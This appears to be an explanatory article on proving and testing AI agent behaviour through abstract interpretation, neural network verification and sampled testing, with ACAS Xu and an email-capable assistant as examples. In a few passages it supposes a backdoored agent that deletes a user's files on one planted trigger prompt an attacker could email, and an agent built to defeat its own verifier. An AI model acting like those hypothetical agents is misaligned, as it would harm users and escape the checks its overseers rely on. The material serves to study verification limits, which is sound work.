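# Sound over-approximation and sampled testing as guarantees of AI agent behaviour

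## What it means to guarantee an agent's behaviour

Sound over-approximation and sampled testing are two ways to support a claim that an AI agent will not do something, such as delete a file or steer an aircraft towards another one. Over-approximation means computing a set that contains everything the agent could do, perhaps along with some things it could not, and checking that nothing in the set breaks the rule. Sampled testing means running the agent many times on randomly chosen inputs and estimating how often it breaks the rule. Finding no violations in the set shows that the agent cannot break the rule, whereas finding none in the test runs shows only that it probably does so rarely.

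### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation from its environment, and a component called the policy picks an action. The action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. The policies discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical weights set during training.

A small, well-studied example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Its policy takes seven inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side) and chooses the one with the lowest score. The developers divided the last two inputs into discrete steps and made a separate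 network for each combination, which gave 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

The other running case is an office assistant: a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. Suppose this assistant can read and write files and read and send email. Its observation is the user's request plus whatever the tools have returned so far, and its action is the next tool call. In the notation of *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), the agent takes a task *t* and an observation history *h* and generates a plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is a tool call or some other action. Each aircraft network has five numerical inputs with physical limits, whereas the assistant takes in text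 on any subject, including emails from strangers.

### Runs, properties and specifications

To prove anything about such a system, one needs a definition of its behaviour, and computer scientists settled on one in the 1980s. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂…, in which a program that stops repeats its final state forever. The system's behaviour is the set *T* of all its possible runs. If the language model picks its words partly at random, a single request can lead to many runs, all of which belong to *T*. A property *P* is the set of acceptable runs. The system has the property when *T* ⊆ *P*, meaning that every run it could produce is acceptable.

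A specification is a property written precisely enough for a machine to check. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) splits the specification for a single network *f* into a precondition φ, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which describes the acceptable outputs. A verifier checks whether *f*(φ) ⊆ ψ. In one ACAS Xu specification, φ covers situations where the intruder is directly ahead, and ψ excludes the advisory "clear of conflict".

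The assistant's specification is harder to write, because no range of numbers corresponds to "confidential" or "rude". Having a language model translate the requirement from plain English does not yet solve this. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original. A verifier that starts from a bad translation may produce a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

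Properties also differ in the evidence that could refute them. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. For the assistant, a similar property might be "it sends no email after opening a file in the payroll folder". *Defining Liveness* defines safety so that every violating run has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation, so a single finite log that includes that point is enough to refute the property.

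A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request to the assistant getting a reply. An unfinished run can still satisfy the property later, so no log, however long, can prove a violation. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, defined as a set of runs, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, engineers often replace the liveness part with a deadline. "Every request gets a reply within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a log can prove a violation by showing a request that went ten minutes without a reply.

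Some requirements compare several runs. Suppose the contents of the payroll file must not influence what the assistant writes to outsiders. A log of one harmless-looking email cannot show whether this holds, because the email might have been different if the file had been different. Security researchers call this kind of requirement noninterference, and Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for any requirement on the whole set of runs. A similar requirement for the aircraft network is that a small change to any input should never change the scores by much. Katz and colleagues checked this by encoding two copies of a network together, which doubles the number of neurons, and got proofs only for small networks.

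Other statements are about probability, such as "the assistant emails the wrong person in fewer than one run in 10,000". A single misdirected email does not refute this. Whether it is true depends on how often each kind of run occurs, which depends on who uses the assistant and for what.

### Two forms of guarantee

Take a safety property *P*. The two claims that people make about it look like this.

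- **All cases:** for every input *x* in a set *X*, every run that starts from *x* satisfies *P*.
- **Failure rate:** when *x* comes from a probability distribution *D*, the chance that the run violates *P* is below *p*, with confidence *c*.

A single violation in *X*, however unlikely, makes the all-cases claim false. In the failure-rate claim, the rate weights each input by how often *D* produces it. The claim's confidence *c* is a property of the test procedure. If many teams used a 99%-confidence procedure, at most 1% of them would get a false bound.

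A proof for all of *X* guarantees a low failure rate in use only if the inputs in use fall inside *X*. If a share ε of them falls outside, the failure rate can be as high as ε. The ACAS Xu proofs, for instance, cover single decisions of the network over stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They give no bound for readings outside those ranges, and they do not show that an aircraft that follows the advisories will avoid a collision.

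A failure rate below *p* rules out failures altogether only if each input in *X* has a probability of at least *p* under *D*. Otherwise, any number of inputs could fail, so long as their combined probability stays below *p*. When quantities vary continuously, as distance and angle do, any exact value has probability zero, so the condition cannot hold. Katz and colleagues saw this gap in earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system, which had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Their own tool proved the "directly ahead" specification on all 42 networks they tried, up to rounding error in its arithmetic. It timed out on another property, and on a third it found an input for which the network gave the wrong advisory, a fault that simulation had already revealed.

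### An agent that fails on one prompt in 10⁵⁰

Suppose the assistant accepts 10⁵⁰ different prompts, about as many as there are strings of 166 bits, or roughly twenty characters. It deletes the user's files on exactly one of these prompts and behaves correctly on all the others.

The all-cases claim is false. The failure-rate claim is true for any *p* that a contract would realistically specify, provided that *D* makes all prompts equally likely. A tester who drew 10¹⁵ prompts would have one chance in 10³⁵ of finding the bad one, and would almost certainly report a clean result without having made a mistake. A sound verifier, meaning one that never reports a false property as proved, could not certify this agent, but it need not find the bad prompt either. It may return "unknown", and a crude verifier would also return "unknown" for a repaired copy of the agent. *Machines that halt resolve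 the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network with inputs of *L* bits can in principle be checked by trying all 2^L of them. But at a billion billion checks per second, trying 10⁵⁰ prompts would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years.

How much the bad prompt matters depends on how prompts are chosen. If they arrived at random, ten billion people sending a thousand each per day for a century would have about four chances in 10³³ of ever triggering it. But real prompts are not random strings. If the bad one is a common greeting followed by a particular date, thousands of people may type it on the same morning. If somebody planted it during training, that person can put it in an email to the assistant. The agent is the same in all these cases. Only *D* has changed, and that can raise the failure rate from negligible to whatever level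 an attacker chooses. A measured rate is therefore most useful when the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and a claim about all cases is most useful when someone hostile chooses the inputs.

### Why no method decides everything

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly determine, for every agent and every property, whether the agent has the property. His theorem covers every property that concerns what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no algorithm answers correctly for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of how the code is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

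Suppose a perfect verifier *V* exists for the property "never deletes a file". Build an agent that contains a copy of *V* and can read its own code, which standard programming techniques allow. The agent runs *V* on itself. If *V* returns "safe", the agent deletes a file; if *V* returns "unsafe", it does nothing. Either way *V* is wrong about this agent, so a perfect verifier cannot exist. Melo and colleagues give a version of this argument for AI models, and it works for any other behaviour in place of deletion. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with an environment instead of computing one output from one input. It treats the whole interaction as a single computation that takes the environment's code and the random draws as input and outputs the resulting history.

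*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain of an AI that can run arbitrary programs. This is true of a verifier that must give the correct answer for every such system, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular one. For example, if the scaffold contains no code that can delete a file, someone may be able to show that the assistant never deletes one by reading the code for an afternoon.

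The theorem forces any automatic method to give something up. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, model a verifier as a procedure that always finishes and returns either "true" or "don't know". They prove that it can be both sound and precise (able to prove every true assertion) only when every assertion is trivial, meaning that it holds for all programs or for none. Soundness alone is easy, since a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound. An introductory course at Brown University describes three choices. Over-approximation gives up precision and sometimes fails to prove true assertions. Testing gives up soundness, since it passes a program based only on the runs observed. The third choice is to give up generality and handle only a restricted class of programs. Oh (2026), in *Program Analysis*, adds the option of giving up automation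 and having people supply the hard steps of the proof.

The restricted class is attractive because it includes common types of neural network. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, writes a small network as a dozen or so lines of arithmetic and "if" statements, with no loops. Such a program always finishes, and exact verification of common network types is possible in principle, but it can take a lot of computation. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. With 300 neurons, each either on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, although in their experiments the tool could skip most of the cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable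 nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is harder still for one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind language models. There it is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory a verifier needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The agent loop can undo this advantage. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a language model which always finishes its own output may, inside an open-ended loop, form a system for which nobody can decide whether it ever stops. A cap on the number of steps makes the question decidable again. Melo and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem never strictly applies to real computers, because their memory is finite, but reply that the checking computer would have to be far larger than the one it checks. A capped loop can also be too large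 to check. An assistant with a limit of 50 steps and 10⁵⁰ possible observations at each has up to 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences of observations to check.

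## Soundness: analysing a set that contains every behaviour

Abstract interpretation runs a program once on a simplified description of a whole set of inputs, instead of checking cases one at a time, and every step of the calculation errs on the side of including too much. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* compares this to a shopper rounding each price up to the next euro, so that four items that cost €14.20 together come to €16. From the rounded total, the shopper can tell that €20 is enough, but not that €15 is, even though it would cover the actual price.

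### Sets, descriptions and transformers

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of program analysis. The theory starts from the program's concrete behaviour, which is the set *C*, for each point in the code, of all states that some run could reach there. A state gives the value of every variable. These sets are usually infinite or too large to list, so the analyst picks an abstract domain, a family of descriptions that a computer can store and compare. A simple one uses intervals, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

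The abstraction function, α, turns a set of states into a description, and the concretisation function, γ, turns a description back into the set of all states that fit it. Applying α and then γ to a set *C* may add states but must not lose any, so *C* ⊆ γ(α(*C*)). Singh and colleagues give the example of two neurons whose only possible states are (0, 1) and (3, −9). Their intervals are [0, 3] and [−9, 1], which also allow (1, 0), a state that never occurs.

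Each statement *F* in the program, such as an addition or a ReLU, then needs a counterpart *F*♯ that works on descriptions. This counterpart is an abstract transformer, and it is sound if, for every description *z*,

*F*(γ(*z*)) ⊆ γ(*F*♯(*z*)).

In other words, running the real statement on any state that fits *z* gives a result that fits the description *F*♯ returns for *z*. For intervals, the transformer for addition is [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and the transformer for ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The ReLU transformer is sound because ReLU never decreases, so inputs between *l* and *u* give outputs between max(0, *l*) and max(0, *u*).

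If *F*₁♯ and *F*₂♯ are both sound, then applying one after the other is also sound. Because *F*₁♯ is sound and running a statement on a larger set keeps all the earlier results, *F*₂(*F*₁(γ(*z*))) ⊆ *F*₂(γ(*F*₁♯(*z*))). Because *F*₂♯ is sound, *F*₂(γ(*F*₁♯(*z*))) ⊆ γ(*F*₂♯(*F*₁♯(*z*))). The same argument works for a network of a hundred layers, so whoever builds a verifier only has to check the soundness of each type of operation once.

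That check has to cover every possible description, and it is easy to get wrong by hand. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write the transformers instead. An automatic solver either proves each proposal sound for all descriptions or returns a counterexample, which goes back to the model with a score for how far the proposal is from being sound. Nobody needs to trust the language model, since the solver rejects anything unsound. In one example, an open-weight Llama model found a sound transformer for HardSigmoid, an activation function for which the literature had none in the domain they were using.

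### Branches and loops

A program with an "if" can take either branch, so the analysis has to follow both. Where the branches meet again, it merges their descriptions with a join. The join of two intervals runs from the smaller lower limit to the larger upper limit. If one branch leaves a variable in [0, 1] and the other in [5, 6], the join is [0, 6], which is sound but includes 3, a value that neither branch produces.

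Loops are harder because the number of iterations may not be known in advance. Cousot and Cousot associate a system of equations with the program and define its properties as an extreme solution of that system. The analysis can look for this solution by evaluating the loop repeatedly until the result stops changing, but this may never finish. Suppose the office assistant's scaffold keeps a counter *n* of tool calls, which starts at 0 and rises by one on each pass. The interval for *n* is [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and it keeps growing without end.

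Widening forces the interval to settle. If the upper limit has grown since the last pass, the analysis replaces it with infinity, which gives [0, ∞). Another pass adds nothing, so the analysis can stop, and the interval is correct for every iteration of the loop in every run. If the loop only continues while *n* is below 50, a further pass that uses this condition narrows the interval to [0, 50]. The calculation takes a few steps whether the cap is 50 or 50 million. It covers all 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences of observations that a 50-step assistant might receive, but it proves only the range of one counter.

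Most networks that verifiers handle have no loops, so joins and widening matter mainly for the ordinary software around a network. For the network itself, the main task is designing good abstract transformers for its layers.

### Why a proof covers inputs that nobody tried

For a network *f* with precondition φ and postcondition ψ, the verifier starts from a description of φ and pushes it through the layers. It ends with a description *D* of the outputs, and soundness guarantees the first half of this chain:

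*f*(φ) ⊆ γ(*D*) ⊆ ψ.

The verifier checks the second half itself, by comparing *D* with the specification. If both halves hold, then for any input *x* in φ, the output *f*(*x*) is in *f*(φ), so it is in γ(*D*), and therefore in ψ. This argument does not depend on whether anyone has run the network on *x*, so the verdict "proved" holds for every input in φ, including those that no tester thought of and those that an attacker picks later.

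*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, a tool that lets each pixel of an image take any value in an interval and can prove in a single analysis that a network gives all the resulting images the same label. The paper applies it to images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Testing every combination of just two values per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

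If the second half of the chain fails, the analysis is inconclusive, because the states outside ψ may be real or the over-approximation may have added them, so verifiers usually look for counterexamples as well. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a tool, PyRAT, that first runs the network on random points and on inputs from adversarial attacks. It returns "false" if it finds a violation, "true" if the analysis succeeds, and "unknown" or "timeout" otherwise. Computers round numbers, so a tool that is sound in exact arithmetic can still make mistakes in practice. PyRAT has a mode that rounds every bound outwards to prevent this.

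### The absolute-value network

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the method working and failing. Its input *x* lies in [−1, 1], and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

When *x* is positive, h₁ equals *x* and h₂ is zero. When *x* is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −*x*. So *y* is the absolute value of *x*, and its true range is [0, 1].

Interval analysis starts with *x* in [−1, 1], so −*x* is also in [−1, 1]. The ReLU transformer maps these intervals to [0, 1] for both h₁ and h₂. Adding these two intervals gives [0, 2] for *y*.

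Every interval was exact before the addition, since h₁ and h₂ each take all values from 0 to 1. But the intervals don't capture the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) lie along two edges of a square, while the intervals include the whole square, even the corner (1, 1), where the sum is 2. To reach that corner, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

The analysis proves that *y* is at most 2.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs, because [0, 2] contains nothing larger. It cannot prove that *y* is at most 1.5, which is true, or that *y* is at most 0.9, which is false because *x* = 1 gives *y* = 1. The intervals alone cannot show which of these two statements is true.

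Sampling has the opposite flaw, because it can miss real violations. A tester who drew 1,000 random values of *x* would never see *y* exceed 1.5, and might reasonably conclude that it never does. But the claim "*y* is at most 0.9999" is false, and the same tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation of it.

In larger networks, the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. Urban's example is a toy network, with four hidden layers of three neurons each, that helps decide whether an aircraft should land or go around. Its six inputs are features of the landing, such as weight and speed, each scaled to [−1, 1]. The largest upper limit in each layer rises from about 6 to 27, then 162, then 1,054. The specification requires one of the two final scores always to exceed the other, but the interval for their difference runs from about −6,171 to 5,000, so the analysis raises an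 alarm.

### Domains for neural networks

Richer domains keep some of the relations between neurons but require more computation. For the networks here, almost all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the input *x* of a ReLU has a lower limit *l* of zero or more, the output equals *x*, and if the upper limit *u* is zero or less, the output is zero. A domain that can express linear relations handles both cases exactly. The formulas below cover the remaining case, where *l* < 0 < *u* and the graph of the ReLU bends inside the interval.

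The **interval domain** gives [0, u] as the output range. It stores two numbers for each neuron and nothing about how neurons vary together. As Lemesle and colleagues point out, it therefore returns [−2, 2] for *x* − *x* when *x* is in [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. It needs only about two operations for each one that the network performs.

**Zonotopes.** Here each neuron has the form c + d₁ε₁ + … + dₘεₘ, where *c* and the *d*s are fixed numbers and each εⱼ is an unknown between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, called noise symbols, so a zonotope records when two neurons depend on the same thing. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are exact, and *x* − *x* comes out as zero. For a ReLU, the output is

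y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)ε_new, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l).

This describes a sloping band between the lines *ax* and *ax* + *b*, which is just tall enough to contain the bent graph. The new noise symbol stands for the position within the band.

For *x* = ε₁ in [−1, 1], the formula gives ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂. Taken alone, this is a looser bound than the interval [0, 1], because it allows values down to −½. But the output is still tied to *x* through ε₁, so in the absolute-value network the ε₁ terms of h₁ and h₂ cancel and leave exactly [0, 1].

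Every ReLU whose input interval includes both negative and positive values adds a noise symbol. With *m* symbols and *d* neurons in a layer, each operation on the layer takes at least on the order of *md* steps. PyRAT can merge symbols to save time, which keeps the analysis sound but loses some of the relations.

**Linear bounds.** DeepPoly and CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, give each neuron a linear function below it and another above it. For a ReLU, the bounds in DeepPoly are

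λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ = 0 or λ = 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (*l*, 0) and (*u*, *u*), and the graph never rises above it because ReLU bends upwards. The lower line never rises above the graph because λ*x* is at most *x* when *x* is positive and at most 0 when *x* is negative. DeepPoly minimises the area between the lines by setting λ to 0 when *u* ≤ −*l* and to 1 otherwise.

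Keeping both lower lines would give a tighter shape, a triangle. Singh, Gehr and colleagues decided against it because a neuron in the next layer that adds up *p* such outputs with positive weights would then get 2ᵖ different lower bounds.

The linear functions refer to neurons in earlier layers, and they are useful because they can be substituted into one another. To find an upper limit for an output, the analysis replaces each neuron the output depends on with that neuron's upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the limit is a linear function of the network's inputs alone. The largest value of that function over a box of inputs is its value at the centre plus, for each input, the absolute value of the weight times half the width of that input's interval.

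Like the zonotope formula, these bounds treat each ReLU separately, so they miss any relation that appears only when several neurons in a layer are considered together. The substitution takes the most computation. In a network with *L* layers of up to *n* neurons, it takes on the order of *n*²*L* steps for one neuron and up to *n*³*L*² for all of them. This is still far fewer than the exponential number of steps in an exact search. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also works for curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, as long as one can find a line below and a line above the curve on the relevant interval.

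A small example shows what the extra work buys. Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, takes inputs x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 3] and the network

o = −ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂) + 0.4 ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂),

and tries to prove that *o* is at least 0.5. Tsao works out the intervals and the zonotopes. The other two rows follow from the formulas above and from the network itself.

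| Method | Computed range of *o* | Proves *o* ≥ 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.44 to 1.08 | No |
| Zonotopes | 0.547 to 1.147 | Yes |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | 0.547 to 1.08 | Yes |
| True range | 0.64 to 1.08 | – |

Tsao's zonotope figures, 0.544 and 1.145, differ slightly because of rounding. The zonotope proves the property, which concerns the lower limit, but its upper limit is looser than the interval analysis's. Neither domain is better everywhere, but a verifier can use both, because if two sets each contain every behaviour, so does their overlap. PyRAT therefore runs the interval analysis alongside the others by default and can keep the tighter limit at each end.

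### Soundness, completeness, accuracy and robustness

A sound analyser reports that a property holds only if it does, and a complete one reports every property that holds. Interval analysis of the absolute-value network is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove the true statement that *y* is at most 1.5.

The verifier that always returns "don't know", which is sound but useless, can also be written as an abstract interpreter. Its domain has a single description, "any value at all", which every transformer returns. Every inclusion in the definition therefore holds, but the interpreter never proves a property worth checking. An analyser that always answers "proved" is complete, since it gives that answer for every true property, but it is unsound and its verdicts are worthless. Soundness therefore guarantees only that a tool's "proved" verdicts are correct. Finding out how often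 the tool proves true properties requires experiments.

By these definitions, a method that searches for adversarial inputs and accepts a network if it finds none is complete but unsound, as Tsao classifies it. It never rejects a network that has the property, because such a network has no violations to find.

Accuracy and robustness, by contrast, are properties of the network, not the analyser. Accuracy is the share of inputs the network gets right. Robustness means the network gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of some input, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Verifiers often check such neighbourhoods because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but only ones close to a chosen image.

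A sound analyser may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. A network can also be robust without being accurate, like the classifier Singh and colleagues mention that gives every input the same label. If a network mistakes a photograph of a pedestrian for a road sign, a sound proof of robustness around that photograph shows that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images.

The aircraft networks have the same weakness. A network that always advised a strong left turn would be unfit for use in an aircraft, but it would satisfy the specification that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. If it ignored its inputs and returned five constant scores, even interval analysis could prove that it met the specification.

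## Precision and false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a sound analysis fails to prove a property that is true, whether the tool reports a warning, "unknown" or a timeout. How often this happens depends on the precision of the analysis, meaning how little its over-approximation adds to the true set of behaviours.

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares the precision of three domains on one small layer. The layer turns four input points into the outputs (1, 2), (4, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 2). Interval analysis encloses these outputs in a rectangle of area 18, and zonotope analysis in a rectangle of area 12. Polyhedra, which are regions with any number of flat sides at any angle, give an area of 5. All three analyses are sound, but only the polyhedron is tight enough to prove, for example, that the second output never exceeds 2.5. Polyhedra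 are rarely practical for whole networks because the number of sides or corners can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Researchers use the word "complete" in two ways. In static analysis (analysing programs without running them), an analysis is complete if its over-approximation loses nothing that matters, so it raises no false alarms. In neural network verification, a tool is complete if it would eventually settle every case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as complete in this second sense on ReLU networks, where it always returns "true" or "false" given enough time. In the limited time users have, a complete verifier can still raise many false alarms.

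### Two ways to tighten a bound

Interval analysis gave the absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an output range of [0, 2] for inputs in [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1]. There are two ways to remove the excess.

One is to replace the intervals with DeepPoly's linear upper bounds. Both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so these bounds are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

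When the analysis adds these two limits, *x* cancels and the sum is 1. Since neither ReLU is negative, the computed range is [0, 1], which proves that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The other way is to keep the crude intervals and split the inputs at zero. On each half, one of the two ReLUs is always zero, so interval analysis gives *y* a range of [0, 1]. Every input belongs to at least one half, so the bound holds for all of them. This takes two analyses instead of one.

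Linear bounds are not always enough. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½)

on the same inputs. It stays at zero while *x* is negative, rises to ½ at x = ½, and falls back to zero at x = 1. The tightest convex description of a single ReLU is the triangle between its bent graph and its upper line. At x = ½, the triangle for ReLU(x) allows values up to ¾, while ReLU(x − ½) can be zero. An analysis that uses these triangles therefore concludes that *y* may reach ¾, and it cannot prove the true statement that *y* never exceeds 0.6. After a split at zero, ReLU(x) is exactly *x* on one side and exactly zero on the other, and the same analysis gives the correct maximum of ½.

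### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats such splits automatically until it has settled every case:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the problem into two smaller cases and go back to step 1 for each.

The property is proved once the bounds prove it in every case. A tool can split the problem into cases by halving the range of one input, or by choosing a ReLU that might be on or off and treating the two possibilities separately. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones. Halving ranges is practical for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph once would create 2³⁰⁷² cases.

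Splitting on ReLUs must end, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum over a box. But if 50 ReLUs are undecided at the start, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations to check, or about 10¹⁵. Good bounds can settle many combinations at once. However, the NP-completeness proof that Katz and colleagues gave with Reluplex implies that bounds cannot be relied on to do this for every network.

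Edoardo Manino's benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It generates logical formulas over yes-or-no variables and turns each into a ReLU network. A formula with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs and *c* + 2*v* hidden neurons. One output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the other is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input brings the first output to at least 1 and keeps the second at or below zero. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve every such formula quickly, and finding a method that can do this is a famous open problem in computer science.

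However, the worst case is a poor guide to any particular network. Four of the tools in the competition solved all 100 of Manino's instances, which had up to 100 variables.

### The limits of fast bounds

Branch and bound computes bounds at every step, so tighter bounds would mean fewer splits. Researchers spent several years tightening them, and then two groups asked how much tighter they could get.

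In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied a large family of methods, including DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes, that replace each activation function separately with a convex region around its graph. No method in this family can be more precise than one that uses the tightest such region, which for a ReLU is a triangle. They proved that methods that solve the dual of the optimisation problem have the same limit, although they seem different.

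Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute that limit on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. For each image, verification gives a lower bound on the smallest pixel change that would alter the label, and an attack gives an upper bound. Even with the best possible relaxation, the upper bound was typically 1.5 to 5 times the lower one. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap. But the best relaxation also closed little of the gap when they measured the share of images an attacker could change successfully and, where they could, compared the relaxation with an exact verifier. Computing the triangle relaxation more efficiently was therefore not going to solve the problem.

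Branch and bound can get past this barrier because each split removes part of the triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents another way, a relaxation that relates a neuron's output to its separate inputs, whereas the triangle relates it only to their weighted sum. A fast method based on this idea proved more than the best possible triangle method could.

Plain interval analysis has more basic limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example of a small network that assigns labels by the sign of its output. The network is robust on each of the ranges [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], but interval analysis returns [−1, 1] for all three. Because that interval contains both positive and negative values, the analysis cannot prove the network robust on any of them.

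Mirman and colleagues proved that a network cannot always be replaced by one that gives the same labels and is easier to analyse. They constructed a dataset of three points on a line and showed that, for any ReLU network that classifies it, there is a valid robustness specification that interval analysis cannot prove. They also considered points spaced two units apart with alternating labels. If there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, interval analysis cannot prove for any network with one hidden layer that the label stays the same within a distance α of each point. For α = ½, this applies from nine points upwards. Some networks with one hidden layer are robust on these points, but interval analysis is too imprecise to prove it.

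These results are compatible with earlier work, which proved that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. The three-point theorem requires proofs for every interval inside the region around each point, however close to the edge, while an approximation may be slightly wrong there. Mirman and colleagues believe that such limits help explain why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was about 60% when they wrote, against more than 95% for ordinary accuracy. That may be right, but we cannot infer from a theorem about points on a line how much of the gap these limits explain.

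### What verifiers can prove in practice

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, provides the best evidence of how often verifiers succeed. In 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost, using settings the teams supplied. The main track had 24 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, image classifiers, power grids and small transformers, with 3,373 instances in total. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

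A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, so it needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one mistake. A wrong proof is penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample. Under these rules, a false alarm only misses the chance to earn points, while a detected unsound answer is heavily penalised. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add them up.

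α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code.

The 94% figure applies only to these benchmarks. The entrants proposed many of them and voted on which to include, so current tools can handle most of them. The transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of the 200 transformer instances.

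Verification of older problems has still become much faster. In the original ACAS Xu experiments, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote the entrant SuperSimple as a baseline, which helps estimate how much the extra techniques in other tools contribute. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN, then tries CROWN again with the slopes of its linear bounds optimised. It never splits a problem into subproblems. It produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

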